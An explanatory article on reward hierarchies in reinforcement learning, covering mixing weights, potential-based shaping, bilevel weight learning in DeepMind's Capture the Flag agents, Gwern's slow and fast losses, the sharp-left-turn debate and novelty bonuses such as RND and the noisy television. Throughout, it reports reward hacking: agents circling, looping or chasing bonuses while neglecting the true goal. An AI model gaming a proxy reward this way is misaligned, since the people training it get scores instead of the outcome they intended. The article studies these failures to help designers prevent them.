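# Reward hierarchies: combining intrinsic, immediate, proxy and ultimate rewards, and learning the weights between them

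## Four kinds of reward and the problem of weighting them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program (the agent) observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Engineers use the method on game-playing programs, robots, recommender systems and language models, but the outcome they care about is often rare or delayed. An agent rewarded only for that outcome has almost nothing to learn from, so designers add other rewards that arrive sooner and train the agent on the sum. A reward hierarchy is such a set of rewards, with the real goal at the top and more frequent but less faithful signals beneath it. A person or a procedure must then decide how much each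 reward counts.

Suppose a robot must fetch a mug from a room at the far end of a building. Each attempt, or episode, starts at the charging dock and ends when the robot hands the mug over. The robot's return for the episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. At γ = 0.9, it counts for less than a hundredth of one percent, so the agent practically ignores it. The agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps in the first case and 10 in the second. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

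The ultimate reward is 1 when a person has the mug in hand and 0 at every other moment, so it matches the goal exactly. But an untrained robot that moves at random may never reach the right room, and it can't learn which way to go from a long run of zeros.

A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that stands in for the ultimate reward because it comes sooner or more often. The designer could reward the robot whenever a load sensor in its gripper registers about the weight of a mug. That reading comes well before the handover and is usually followed by it, but lifting a stapler could produce the same reading. Immediate reward is feedback at or soon after each action, such as a small penalty for every collision. It arrives constantly, but a robot can avoid the collision penalty by standing still.

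An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience or internal state. Novelty and prediction-error bonuses are examples, and the robot might earn one for each spot its camera has not recorded before. Such a bonus does not depend on the mug, so it can be computed without knowing where the mug is, but it also gives the robot no particular reason to look for the mug. Rewards that come from the task or the environment are extrinsic.

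The labels can overlap. A reward for each step towards the right room is both immediate and a proxy for reaching the room. The differences that matter for weighting are how often a reward arrives (dense rewards come at most steps, sparse ones rarely or only at the end) and how closely it tracks the goal. Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of the field, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, lists the usual defects of rewards in real tasks: they are sparse, delayed, coarse (one score for a whole attempt) or an imperfect proxy for the intended objective. Adding a second reward to fix one of these defects can easily introduce another.

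### The weighted sum and a threshold

Write U, P, M and I for the ultimate, proxy, immediate and intrinsic rewards at a given step. The mixed reward is

R = U + λ₁P + λ₂M + λ₃I

where each λ (lambda) is a mixing weight. The ultimate reward needs no weight of its own, since multiplying the whole sum by a positive constant does not change which policy is best.

It is tempting to think that a small enough weight is harmless. How small is small enough? Suppose that a task pays 1 on completion, that completing it takes T steps, and that the episode then ends. Suppose also that a repeatable bonus pays b at every step for as long as the agent stays in the episode. An agent that finishes collects T bonuses and then the 1:

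finishing: b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀ

An agent that never finishes collects the bonus for ever:

staying: b/(1 − γ)

The second minus the first is γᵀ × [b/(1 − γ) − 1]. Since γᵀ is positive, staying beats finishing exactly when b > 1 − γ, regardless of the task's length T. Length doesn't matter because the agent eventually reaches a point one action away from completion, where it can either take 1 and stop or keep collecting bonuses worth b/(1 − γ).

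With γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01, so a bonus worth slightly more than a hundredth of the goal is enough to make the best policy one that never reaches the goal. At γ = 0.999 the threshold is 0.001. Designers raise γ so that a distant goal will influence the agent's behavior, but this also allows smaller bonuses to draw the agent away from that goal.

The threshold changes if the bonus is available only at one spot, so that the robot earns none of it while it works. Staying there then yields a higher return than finishing the task when b exceeds γᵀ(1 − γ), which is about 0.004 for a 100-step task at γ = 0.99. A time limit on the episode helps by limiting how many bonuses the robot can collect, and a bonus given only once cannot accumulate. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, makes the same distinction. It finds that repeated per-step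 bonuses in tasks that end can favour longer episodes or delayed finishing, while a one-time milestone bonus does not accumulate but can still change which route earns the most reward.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on its reward function without producing the outcome its designer intended. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes it with two functions: a true reward that expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, and a proxy reward that only approximates the true reward but is the one the agent maximizes. In a reward hierarchy, reward hacking typically takes the form of displacement, where the agent pursues a lower-level reward at the expense of the outcome that reward should serve.

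### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

The classic case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Early experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on one half of each circle and losing none on the other.

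Extra rewards of this sort go by the name of reward shaping. A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the extra reward and gave a form that avoids them. Choose any function Φ (phi) of the state, the potential. For the robot, Φ could be minus the walking distance to the goal. For each move from a state s to a next state s′, add

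F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. To see why it is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each intermediate term, such as γΦ(s₁) or γ²Φ(s₂), appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero in every state that ends an episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same constant, and the policy that was best before is still best. In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, provided that Φ is bounded.

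The agent no longer benefits from circling. A loop of L steps that returns to its starting state s₀ earns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is close to zero for a short loop because the agent loses roughly as much reward riding away as it gains riding back. The mixing weight λ also no longer affects which policy is best, because λF is itself potential-based, with potential λΦ. The weighting problem would be much smaller if designers could write every auxiliary reward in this form, but they mostly cannot. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also gives the converse result that any other kind of added reward may produce suboptimal policies without further assumptions about the task.

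Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) compared the two forms in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid to a goal, through the only gap in a line of wall or lava, while seeing only a small patch around itself. It learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in much of the later work on mixed rewards. PPO collects a batch of experience and shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, limiting how much each batch can change the policy. One version of the agent received a potential-based reward for straight-line distance to the goal. Another received the same distance signal in the bicycle's form, which rewarded getting closer but did not penalize moving away.

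None of the 20 runs with the bicycle-style bonus learned the task, while the potential-based version finished with a 97% success rate on the wall task and 61% on the lava task. The bicycle-style runs failed because the agent could get more reward by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells than by completing the task. Each round trip takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118. That is about 0.02 per step, twice the threshold of 0.01 at the study's γ of 0.99. Repeated forever, the loop is worth about 2.0, while the reward for the task itself is at most 1.

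### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee concerns the best policy, which agents in training do not have. PPO learns from the rewards of individual steps and short stretches, over which the bonuses have not yet cancelled. In the lava task, the potential is negative everywhere except in the states that end an episode, where it must be zero. Falling into lava ends an episode, so the fatal step earns a bonus. Halfway along the path, this bonus is about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses cancel over the whole episode, and death is never the best choice. Yet in the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with about 23% without shaping.

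A better potential helped when the agent's difficulty was finding a path to the goal. On the lava task, measuring distance along the shortest open path raised average success over training from 0.56 without shaping to 0.84. But on the wall task, with the agent's view limited to 5 × 5 cells, 3 of 10 runs with this potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while every unshaped run learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a small reward that the shaping formula gives at each step to an agent far from the goal, even when it stands still. They shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

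An equivalence that Bahrpeyma credits to Eric Wiewiora helps make sense of such results. For a simple learner that keeps a table of value estimates, adding F has the same effect as starting the table at Φ. The potential is a first guess about which states are good. A bad guess does not change which behavior is best, but the agent has to unlearn it. Even a good guess may speed up learning only slightly on a simulated or real machine with many joints. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found only marginal gains in learning speed on a humanoid robot, though the potential-based terms were significantly more robust to scaling than ordinary ones. That robustness may be more useful than speed to anyone who has to set weights by hand.

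The theorem does not cover novelty bonuses. A robot gets a much smaller bonus for its tenth visit to a corridor than for its first, so the bonus depends on the robot's history, and no fixed function of its position can produce it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two bonuses in current use, E3B and NovelD, are not potential-based and may alter the best policy.

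One correction, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes et al., 2024), extends the potential to arbitrary variables, including history, and converts any bonus into this extended form. In one version, all the intrinsic reward the agent received has been subtracted by the end of the episode. This preserves the original goal but can also cancel the benefit of the bonus. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, Bahrpeyma reports that the earlier corrections did no better than exploration without any bonus. A later method, which adjusts the bonus only as much as needed to keep worse actions ranked below better ones, retained the benefit. It relies on the agent's running estimates of which actions are better, and its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

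Language-model training uses the same idea more loosely. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models that use software tools, scores a tool call by how much it changes a probe's estimate of the final outcome, which is a difference of potentials with γ = 1. Because the probe is approximate and training rescales rewards across groups of attempts, the paper uses the theorem to argue that the design is sound but doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole system.

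A more basic limit is that the theorem assumes the sum includes the ultimate reward, since it compares the best policy with shaping to the best policy without it. When the goal is something like a user's satisfaction a year from now, training often uses a learned or measured substitute instead. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the training signal is also best for the goal.

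### Choosing the weights: two loops

Most auxiliary rewards, then, need a weight, and the weight can change what the agent ends up doing. The natural test of a set of weights is to train an agent with them and see how it does on the thing that matters. Let λ stand for all the weights together, and let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π in ultimate reward alone. The problem has two levels:

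inner loop: π(λ) = the policy that results from training on the mixed reward with weights λ

outer loop: choose the λ that makes J(π(λ)) as large as possible

The auxiliary rewards appear only in the inner loop. Weights that make the agent collect more novelty or more load-sensor readings don't score higher unless this leads to more mugs.

In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) make the weight a function of the state and action, so the same bonus can count in one situation and not in another. One of their tests is a pole balanced on a cart. The environment gives −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, and a shaping reward adds 0.1 for each push in the direction of the lean. The inner loop trains on both rewards, and the outer loop adjusts the weights by their effect on the true reward. In their experiments on this and other simulated control tasks, the method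 exploited helpful shaping rewards and ignored unhelpful ones. In some tests it also made use of harmful ones, which is possible because a weight can be negative. An earlier method forced the weights to add up to one, on the assumption that every auxiliary reward helps.

The formula leaves some choices open. Several policies may tie for best on the mixed reward but differ on the ultimate one, so the outer score can depend on which one the inner loop returns. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a rule for choosing among them. The outer score also does not have to be a sum of step rewards. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) uses a separate score for the whole attempt, such as whether the agent succeeded or how long it took. The weights can also overfit, so *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for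 Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores agents in the outer loop on validation levels that they did not train on.

Researchers have run the outer loop by hand, by evolution and by differentiating through the agent's learning updates. All three methods need observations of the ultimate reward, but designers add other rewards because those observations are scarce. If a designer scores the outer loop with a proxy instead, the proxy can displace the ultimate reward there, affecting the weights as well as the agent's behaviour.

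The observations are also noisy. In the simplest setup, testing one set of weights takes a whole training run, and the result depends heavily on chance. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained ten unshaped agents on the lava task with identical settings and different random seeds, average success over training had a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.32. With that much variation, it is hard to tell from one run per setting whether a good result came from the weights or the seed.

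## Rewards chosen by selection, from evolution to the Capture the Flag agents

The simplest way to run the outer loop is to try many reward functions, let agents learn from each one, and keep the function whose agents do best. Natural selection has worked in roughly this way on animals. An animal learns from hunger, pain, sweetness and curiosity rather than from its number of grandchildren, which it may never see. It inherits these drives because ancestors who learned from them left more offspring.

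Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. Their optimal reward framework starts from a particular learning agent, a set of reward functions that it could use, and a range of environments. A fitness function F gives a single score to the agent's whole lifetime h, from its first step to its last. The optimal reward function is

r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h), when the agent learns from r in environments sampled from the range

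This is the two-loop problem with fitness as the outer score. Fitness covers clumsy early learning as well as the final policy, so a reward that speeds up learning scores higher even if the final behavior is the same. The reward function doesn't have to include the fitness measure.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating ended its hunger for one step, and its fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. The food and water corners changed between lifetimes, so each agent had to learn the way between them during its 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or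 not.

The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, with large positive rewards after eating. A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst itself did not reduce fitness. Every function that beat the best purely hunger-based reward included a thirst penalty, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some other functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they made this so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough, which is an example of displacement. The search rejected those functions because it scored them on food.

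The search was exhaustive. Each score was an average over many simulated lifetimes, repeated for several learning rates and several rates of random action. This is practical on a small grid but not for an agent that takes weeks to train. One alternative, used in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010), is to adjust the reward by gradient steps while the agent learns.

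### Why the best reward may differ from the goal

An agent scored on eating can do better when it is also rewarded for something else. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) explain this by the agent's limits. They conjecture that an agent with unlimited computation would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. A limited agent may need such a reward, and which reward it needs depends on the limit.

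They tested this on a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The agent could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, no plan reached it, so all actions looked equally good and the agent moved at random. The alternative reward was a weighted sum of a reward for eating and a recency bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights for each planning depth.

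With no planning, the agent acted randomly, so no reward could help. With eight or more steps of planning, it could find a route to the worm from anywhere, so rewarding only eating was optimal. With one to seven steps, the bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

They then hid the worm from the agent until it stood on the same square. Even unlimited planning was now not enough, because the agent kept no record of which corridors it had just checked. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report the results for lifetimes of 10,000 steps:

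| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on recency | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than random movement. Its model of the world wrongly predicted food in places where it had eaten before, and the agent got stuck.

In the best mixture, the weight on the bonus was almost seven times the weight on the goal. The bonus still served the goal rather than displacing it, because the bonus for an action drops as soon as the agent has taken it. The agent therefore earns most by touring the whole grid, which takes it past the worms. The bonus partly made up for the agent's lack of memory. In longer runs by Sorg and colleagues, the agent with the bonus ate at about 65% of the rate of an agent that kept track of the corridors it had visited.

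Potential-based shaping could not have produced this improvement, because it preserves the best policy, and the best policy under the agent's faulty model was the problem. Singh and colleagues point out that the agent needed a lasting change in behavior.

Weights that compensate for an agent's limitation may also work in other environments where the same limitation matters. Sorg and colleagues built one grid with a dark room, where the agent could not tell two squares apart, and another with a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. In both, the agent did best by going around the spot it could not model. The reward combined eating, a penalty for places where the agent's predictions had been wrong, and a small bonus for rarely tried actions. With weights tuned in the dark room, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step in the windy grid, compared with 0.081 with weights tuned in the windy grid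 itself and 0.034 with a reward for eating only. The two grids are similar, so this is only modest evidence that such weights transfer.

In another grid experiment, an agent could open boxes to get food, but in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of its 20,000-step life. The best reward function penalized hunger slightly less while a box was half-open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and when food appeared it could start eating at once. An observer would probably call the early box-opening play. The experiment bears on the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward because the same search, using the same measure, produced the rewards for both opening boxes and eating.

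Singh and colleagues concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded behavior leads to fitness. Eating is near the most direct end, and play is further from it. They observe that even sex only predicts evolutionary success. On this view, curiosity needs a weight for the same reason any proxy does, and the right weight depends on the agent and its surroundings.

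### Capture the Flag

The clearest large-scale case of learned weights is a group of agents built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained them to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it home. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen image and the game points, and each match used a randomly generated map.

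Winning was the ultimate reward, but it was almost useless for training the agents directly. A match lasted 4,500 actions and the agents' discount factor was 0.99, so at the first action, a win at the end counted for about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of its full value. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues instead let each agent learn from 13 kinds of game event, using its own set of weights for them. The table lists the events, the sign of each starting weight, and the points from Quake's scoring system, which the comparison agents used as fixed rewards.

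| Event | Starting sign | Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent, who has the flag | − | 0 |
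| Opponent tags the agent, who has no flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

With w for an agent's 13 weights, the two loops are

inner loop: maximize the expected discounted sum of w(event) over a match

outer loop: choose w, along with settings such as the learning rate, to maximize the probability that the agent's team wins

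Winning affects the agent only through the choice of reward weights and of which agents survive. The inner loop does not use the win.

The outer loop used population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Thirty agents trained at once, in two-against-two matches with players of similar skill from the same population. Match results determined each agent's Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. The system periodically compared two agents, using their ratings to estimate which would win if each formed a whole team. If the comparison went against an agent (the paper gives a threshold of 70% win probability), it copied the other agent's neural network, reward weights and training settings. Each copied reward weight and training setting then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent had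 to play at least 1,000 more games before it could change again.

These mutations multiply a weight, so they cannot change its sign. The researchers had already decided which events mattered and whether each was good or bad, and the outer loop only adjusted the sizes of the weights. If each weight mutates independently, about half of all copies keep all 13 reward weights unchanged.

Copying the network along with the reward weights saves a lot of computation, because new reward weights can be tried without training from scratch. It also makes it harder to judge the reward weights themselves. An agent might win because of its rewards, its learning rate or the skill it acquired under earlier rewards, and the copy inherits all three. Jaderberg and colleagues list this greedy selection among the method's limitations, along with the difficulty of keeping the population diverse.

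The weights also changed during training. Early on, the agents had a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled, and the agents defended their home base more often. The outer loop had in effect found a schedule of weights that suited beginners first and skilled players later.

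To isolate the effect of learned rewards, the researchers compared two agents with the same network design, both trained in a population. One used the fixed Quake points and the other evolved weights. In a test without opponents, where two copies of an agent fetched flags together on unfamiliar maps, the agent with fixed points scored 14 flags per match and the agent with evolved weights scored 23. Adding a network that worked on two timescales, the study's other main innovation, raised the score to 37. The first comparison supports learning the weights, but the test used a variant of the game that the agents had not trained on. Quake's points are also a default scoring system, and a careful designer might have closed part of the gap by adjusting them by hand.

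The full agents beat strong human players, and on maps new to both sides a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. But after six hours of practice, two professional games testers could consistently beat the agents on one fixed, complex map by learning their preferred routes and coordinating to avoid them. An outer loop can only correct weaknesses that show up in its own tests, which here were matches between agents in the population.

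According to Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the two-level approach proved valuable for AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent that DeepMind unveiled in January 2019. Later researchers have mostly learned intrinsic rewards by gradient, though a 2026 project returned to searching over an agent's drives. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) returns to the biological question by simulating agents that are born, learn from inherited rewards and die. Selection can only set a weight that affects survival. In the simulations, too much food stopped rewards from evolving, and the rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food.

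### Gwern's account of slow and fast losses

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, treats the Capture the Flag agents as one example of a general pattern. A loss is a quantity a learner tries to reduce, so it is a reward with the sign reversed. Gwern argues that many systems have a slow, inefficient outer loss that measures actual outcomes, such as death, bankruptcy or a lost match, and a fast inner loss that drives most of the learning but may be wrong. The outer loss limits how far the inner one can go wrong.

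Gwern's main illustration is a business whose owner gets no feedback except whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions about whom to hire, what to rent and where to advertise, and at the end receives one bit of information. If the company fails, the cause could be the accountant, the research budget, the location of the headquarters or a new regulation, and one bankruptcy isn't enough to tell which. Across many companies, however, good decisions will be more common among the survivors, so learning this way works, but extremely slowly.

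A real company therefore makes decisions using internal measures such as its number of daily users. These are available quickly but can be wrong, and a company that follows a bad one for long enough runs out of money. In Capture the Flag, the event rewards serve the same purpose. Gwern describes how they could mislead an agent, which might collect points on its own but fail to coordinate with its teammate and lose. Selection on wins would eventually remove such an agent.

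Market selection can be slow, since a large corporation may take decades to fail. Gwern's example is the retailer Sears. Selection also needs accurate copying to produce steady improvement. Companies vary and fail, but they copy themselves poorly, and a new division often lacks whatever made its parent successful. The market therefore removes some bad companies without reliably multiplying the good ones. A neural network can be duplicated exactly, which is one reason selection worked so much faster on DeepMind's thirty agents.

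Gwern applies the same account to pain, asking why it should hurt when a simple warning could carry the same information. Part of the answer comes from researchers' attempts to create artificial pain for patients who had lost feeling through leprosy or diabetes. They made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and gave a warning, but patients ignored the warnings because carrying on had an immediate benefit and the injury came later. When the researchers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

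Ordinary pain has no such switch. A person can accept it for the sake of something better, as with a vaccination, but cannot decide that it will stop counting. Gwern argues that this makes the painfulness of pain an outer loss, which keeps plans consistent with the actual state of the body. It seems more accurate to call pain a proxy reward whose weight the person cannot change, because it stands in for bodily damage and can be wrong, as chronic pain shows. The outer loss is death or failure to reproduce, which set that weight over many generations. The example still illustrates that a corrective signal in a reward hierarchy does little good if the learner can turn it off whenever it interferes with a nearer reward.

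### Does AI training resemble evolution?

People also use the comparison with evolution to forecast what AI will do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans pursue many other things, and their abilities grew very suddenly by evolutionary standards. Some writers expect AI training to produce a similar jump in abilities, called a "sharp left turn", after which the methods that kept a system aligned with human aims no longer work.

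Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that AI training is structured differently from evolution. In most species, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Pope roughly estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture allowed people to pass on part of what they had learned. AI developers tune the training process on much smaller models and then put most of their computing power into one large run, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the learner and making one small change to its design.

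This objection applies to the forecast and to the idea that AI training in general works like selection over lifetimes. It does not refute the narrower claim that a scarce but accurate signal can tune a frequent but unreliable one. The Capture the Flag agents did have two loops, but they differed from evolution in the ways that Pope says matter. At the study's batch size, an agent made about 1,400 learning updates in the 1,000 games between possible changes to its rewards, far fewer than a billion. A successful agent also passed on its whole trained network.

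Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He argues against a scenario in which an automated outer search does most of the design work and produces a learning algorithm that its makers do not understand. His reasons are that learning algorithms are slow to run, so searching over them takes a lot of computation, and that they rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out. But he considers it quite plausible that developers will use an outer loop to adjust a handful of understandable settings. The Capture the Flag agents' thirteen reward weights for named game events fit that description well.

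A commenter replied that Byrnes was underrating such searches, citing AlphaStar's population of agents and a 2021 project by Co-Reyes and colleagues. That project searched over formulas for a learning rule and arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method that trains predictions on later predictions. Byrnes answered that people had written nearly all of the surrounding program and had deliberately made the search space broad enough to include known methods. By his count, the search supplied at most 104 bits. He argued that outer loops can choose settings well but are too slow to produce most of a complicated design.

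The main reply to Pope is about how much an imperfect comparison can show. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope dismisses any example whose mechanism is understood and does not directly apply to AI, and that sceptics do not use this standard elsewhere. A commenter defending Pope on that post replied that two cases can look alike but have entirely different causes, and that we can then learn nothing about one from the other.

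*A lens on the sharp left turn* suggests asking how much "slack" a system has, meaning how far an inner learner can go before the outer process corrects it. This makes the dispute a question of degree, which is more useful for setting reward weights. Slack was small in Capture the Flag, where each match produced a result after five minutes. It is much larger when the outcome is a user's satisfaction a year later, because an agent can spend the year learning from badly chosen weights.

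## Prediction error and novelty bonuses, the noisy television and the alarm

Searching over reward functions takes a lot of computation, so researchers more often write one bonus and choose its weight by hand. Most such bonuses reward novelty, in the hope that an agent that keeps visiting new places will eventually find the goal.

### Three novelty bonuses

The simplest bonus counts visits. If the agent has taken action a in state x N(x, a) times, it receives

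β / √N(x, a)

where β is the mixing weight. The error of an average over N samples shrinks as 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least about the consequences of an action.

Counting breaks down when the agent sees images, because it rarely sees exactly the same screen twice and almost every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Let ρ be the probability of the current screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were simply counting, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the total number of screens so far. Solving for N gives

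N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.02. If seeing the screen once more raises ρ to 0.03, the pseudo-count N is about 2 and the screen is nearly new. If ρ rises only to 0.0201, N is about 196. The agent received a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where the 0.05 was chosen by a coarse search over weights.

The game Montezuma's Revenge made these bonuses famous. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

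An agent can also earn a bonus for failing to predict what its actions will do. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar places and improve with experience. But predicting every pixel is a bad target, since leaves moving in a breeze stay unpredictable and don't matter to the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore made the predictions in a learned feature space. Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) has three parts:

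- an encoder, which turns an image s into a list of features φ(s)
- an inverse model, which guesses the action from the features before and after it
- a forward model, which predicts the next features from the current features and the action

The bonus is the forward model's squared error, where φ̂ is the prediction and η (eta) the weight:

(η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The encoder is trained to produce features that help the inverse model identify the action, and representing the leaves wouldn't help. In a nine-room maze where the only reward was at a goal at least 270 steps away, the agent with ICM learned to reach the goal every time, and the agent without it never did. When the goal was 350 steps away, the agent with ICM reached it in two-thirds of runs, while a version that predicted pixels always failed. ICM also worked when white noise filled 40% of the image.

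Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the need to predict the environment at all. Random network distillation (RND) uses a neural network f with random, frozen parameters, and trains a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on each image x that the agent sees. The bonus is the remaining error:

‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is low on images similar to those seen in training and high on unfamiliar ones. The output of f is always the same for a given image.

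On Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm (PPO) without a bonus. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. RND used a discount factor of 0.999 for the game score and 0.99 for the bonus, so the agent looked about 1,000 steps ahead for points but only 100 for novelty. Raising the bonus's factor to 0.999 made the agent perform worse.

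The success did not generalize well. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) compared several bonuses using the same learning algorithm and amount of training. Newer bonuses gained little or nothing over older ones on Montezuma's Revenge. On five of six hard-exploration games, the bonus methods did about as well as an agent that explored only by taking occasional random actions.

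Even on Montezuma's Revenge, RND mostly encouraged exploration of short-term consequences. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors. This means giving up the immediate reward for opening easier doors, and the novelty bonus was rarely enough to make the agent do that.

### The noisy television

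A novelty bonus works only if novelty leads towards the goal, as it often does in games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), agents trained on prediction error alone, without seeing the score, outscored a random player in 70 to 75% of Atari games, depending on the features used. The researchers suggest that game designers arrange levels so that progress keeps bringing something new. But in a few games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

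Randomness can break this link, because even a perfect model makes errors when the outcome of an action is random. An agent rewarded for error therefore keeps repeating that action. Researchers had long illustrated this problem with an imaginary television showing noise before Burda and colleagues built one.

The researchers used a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The only reward in the task was 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained only on this reward never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. They report that learning slowed "drastically", and they show the slowdown in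 learning curves but don't quantify it. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

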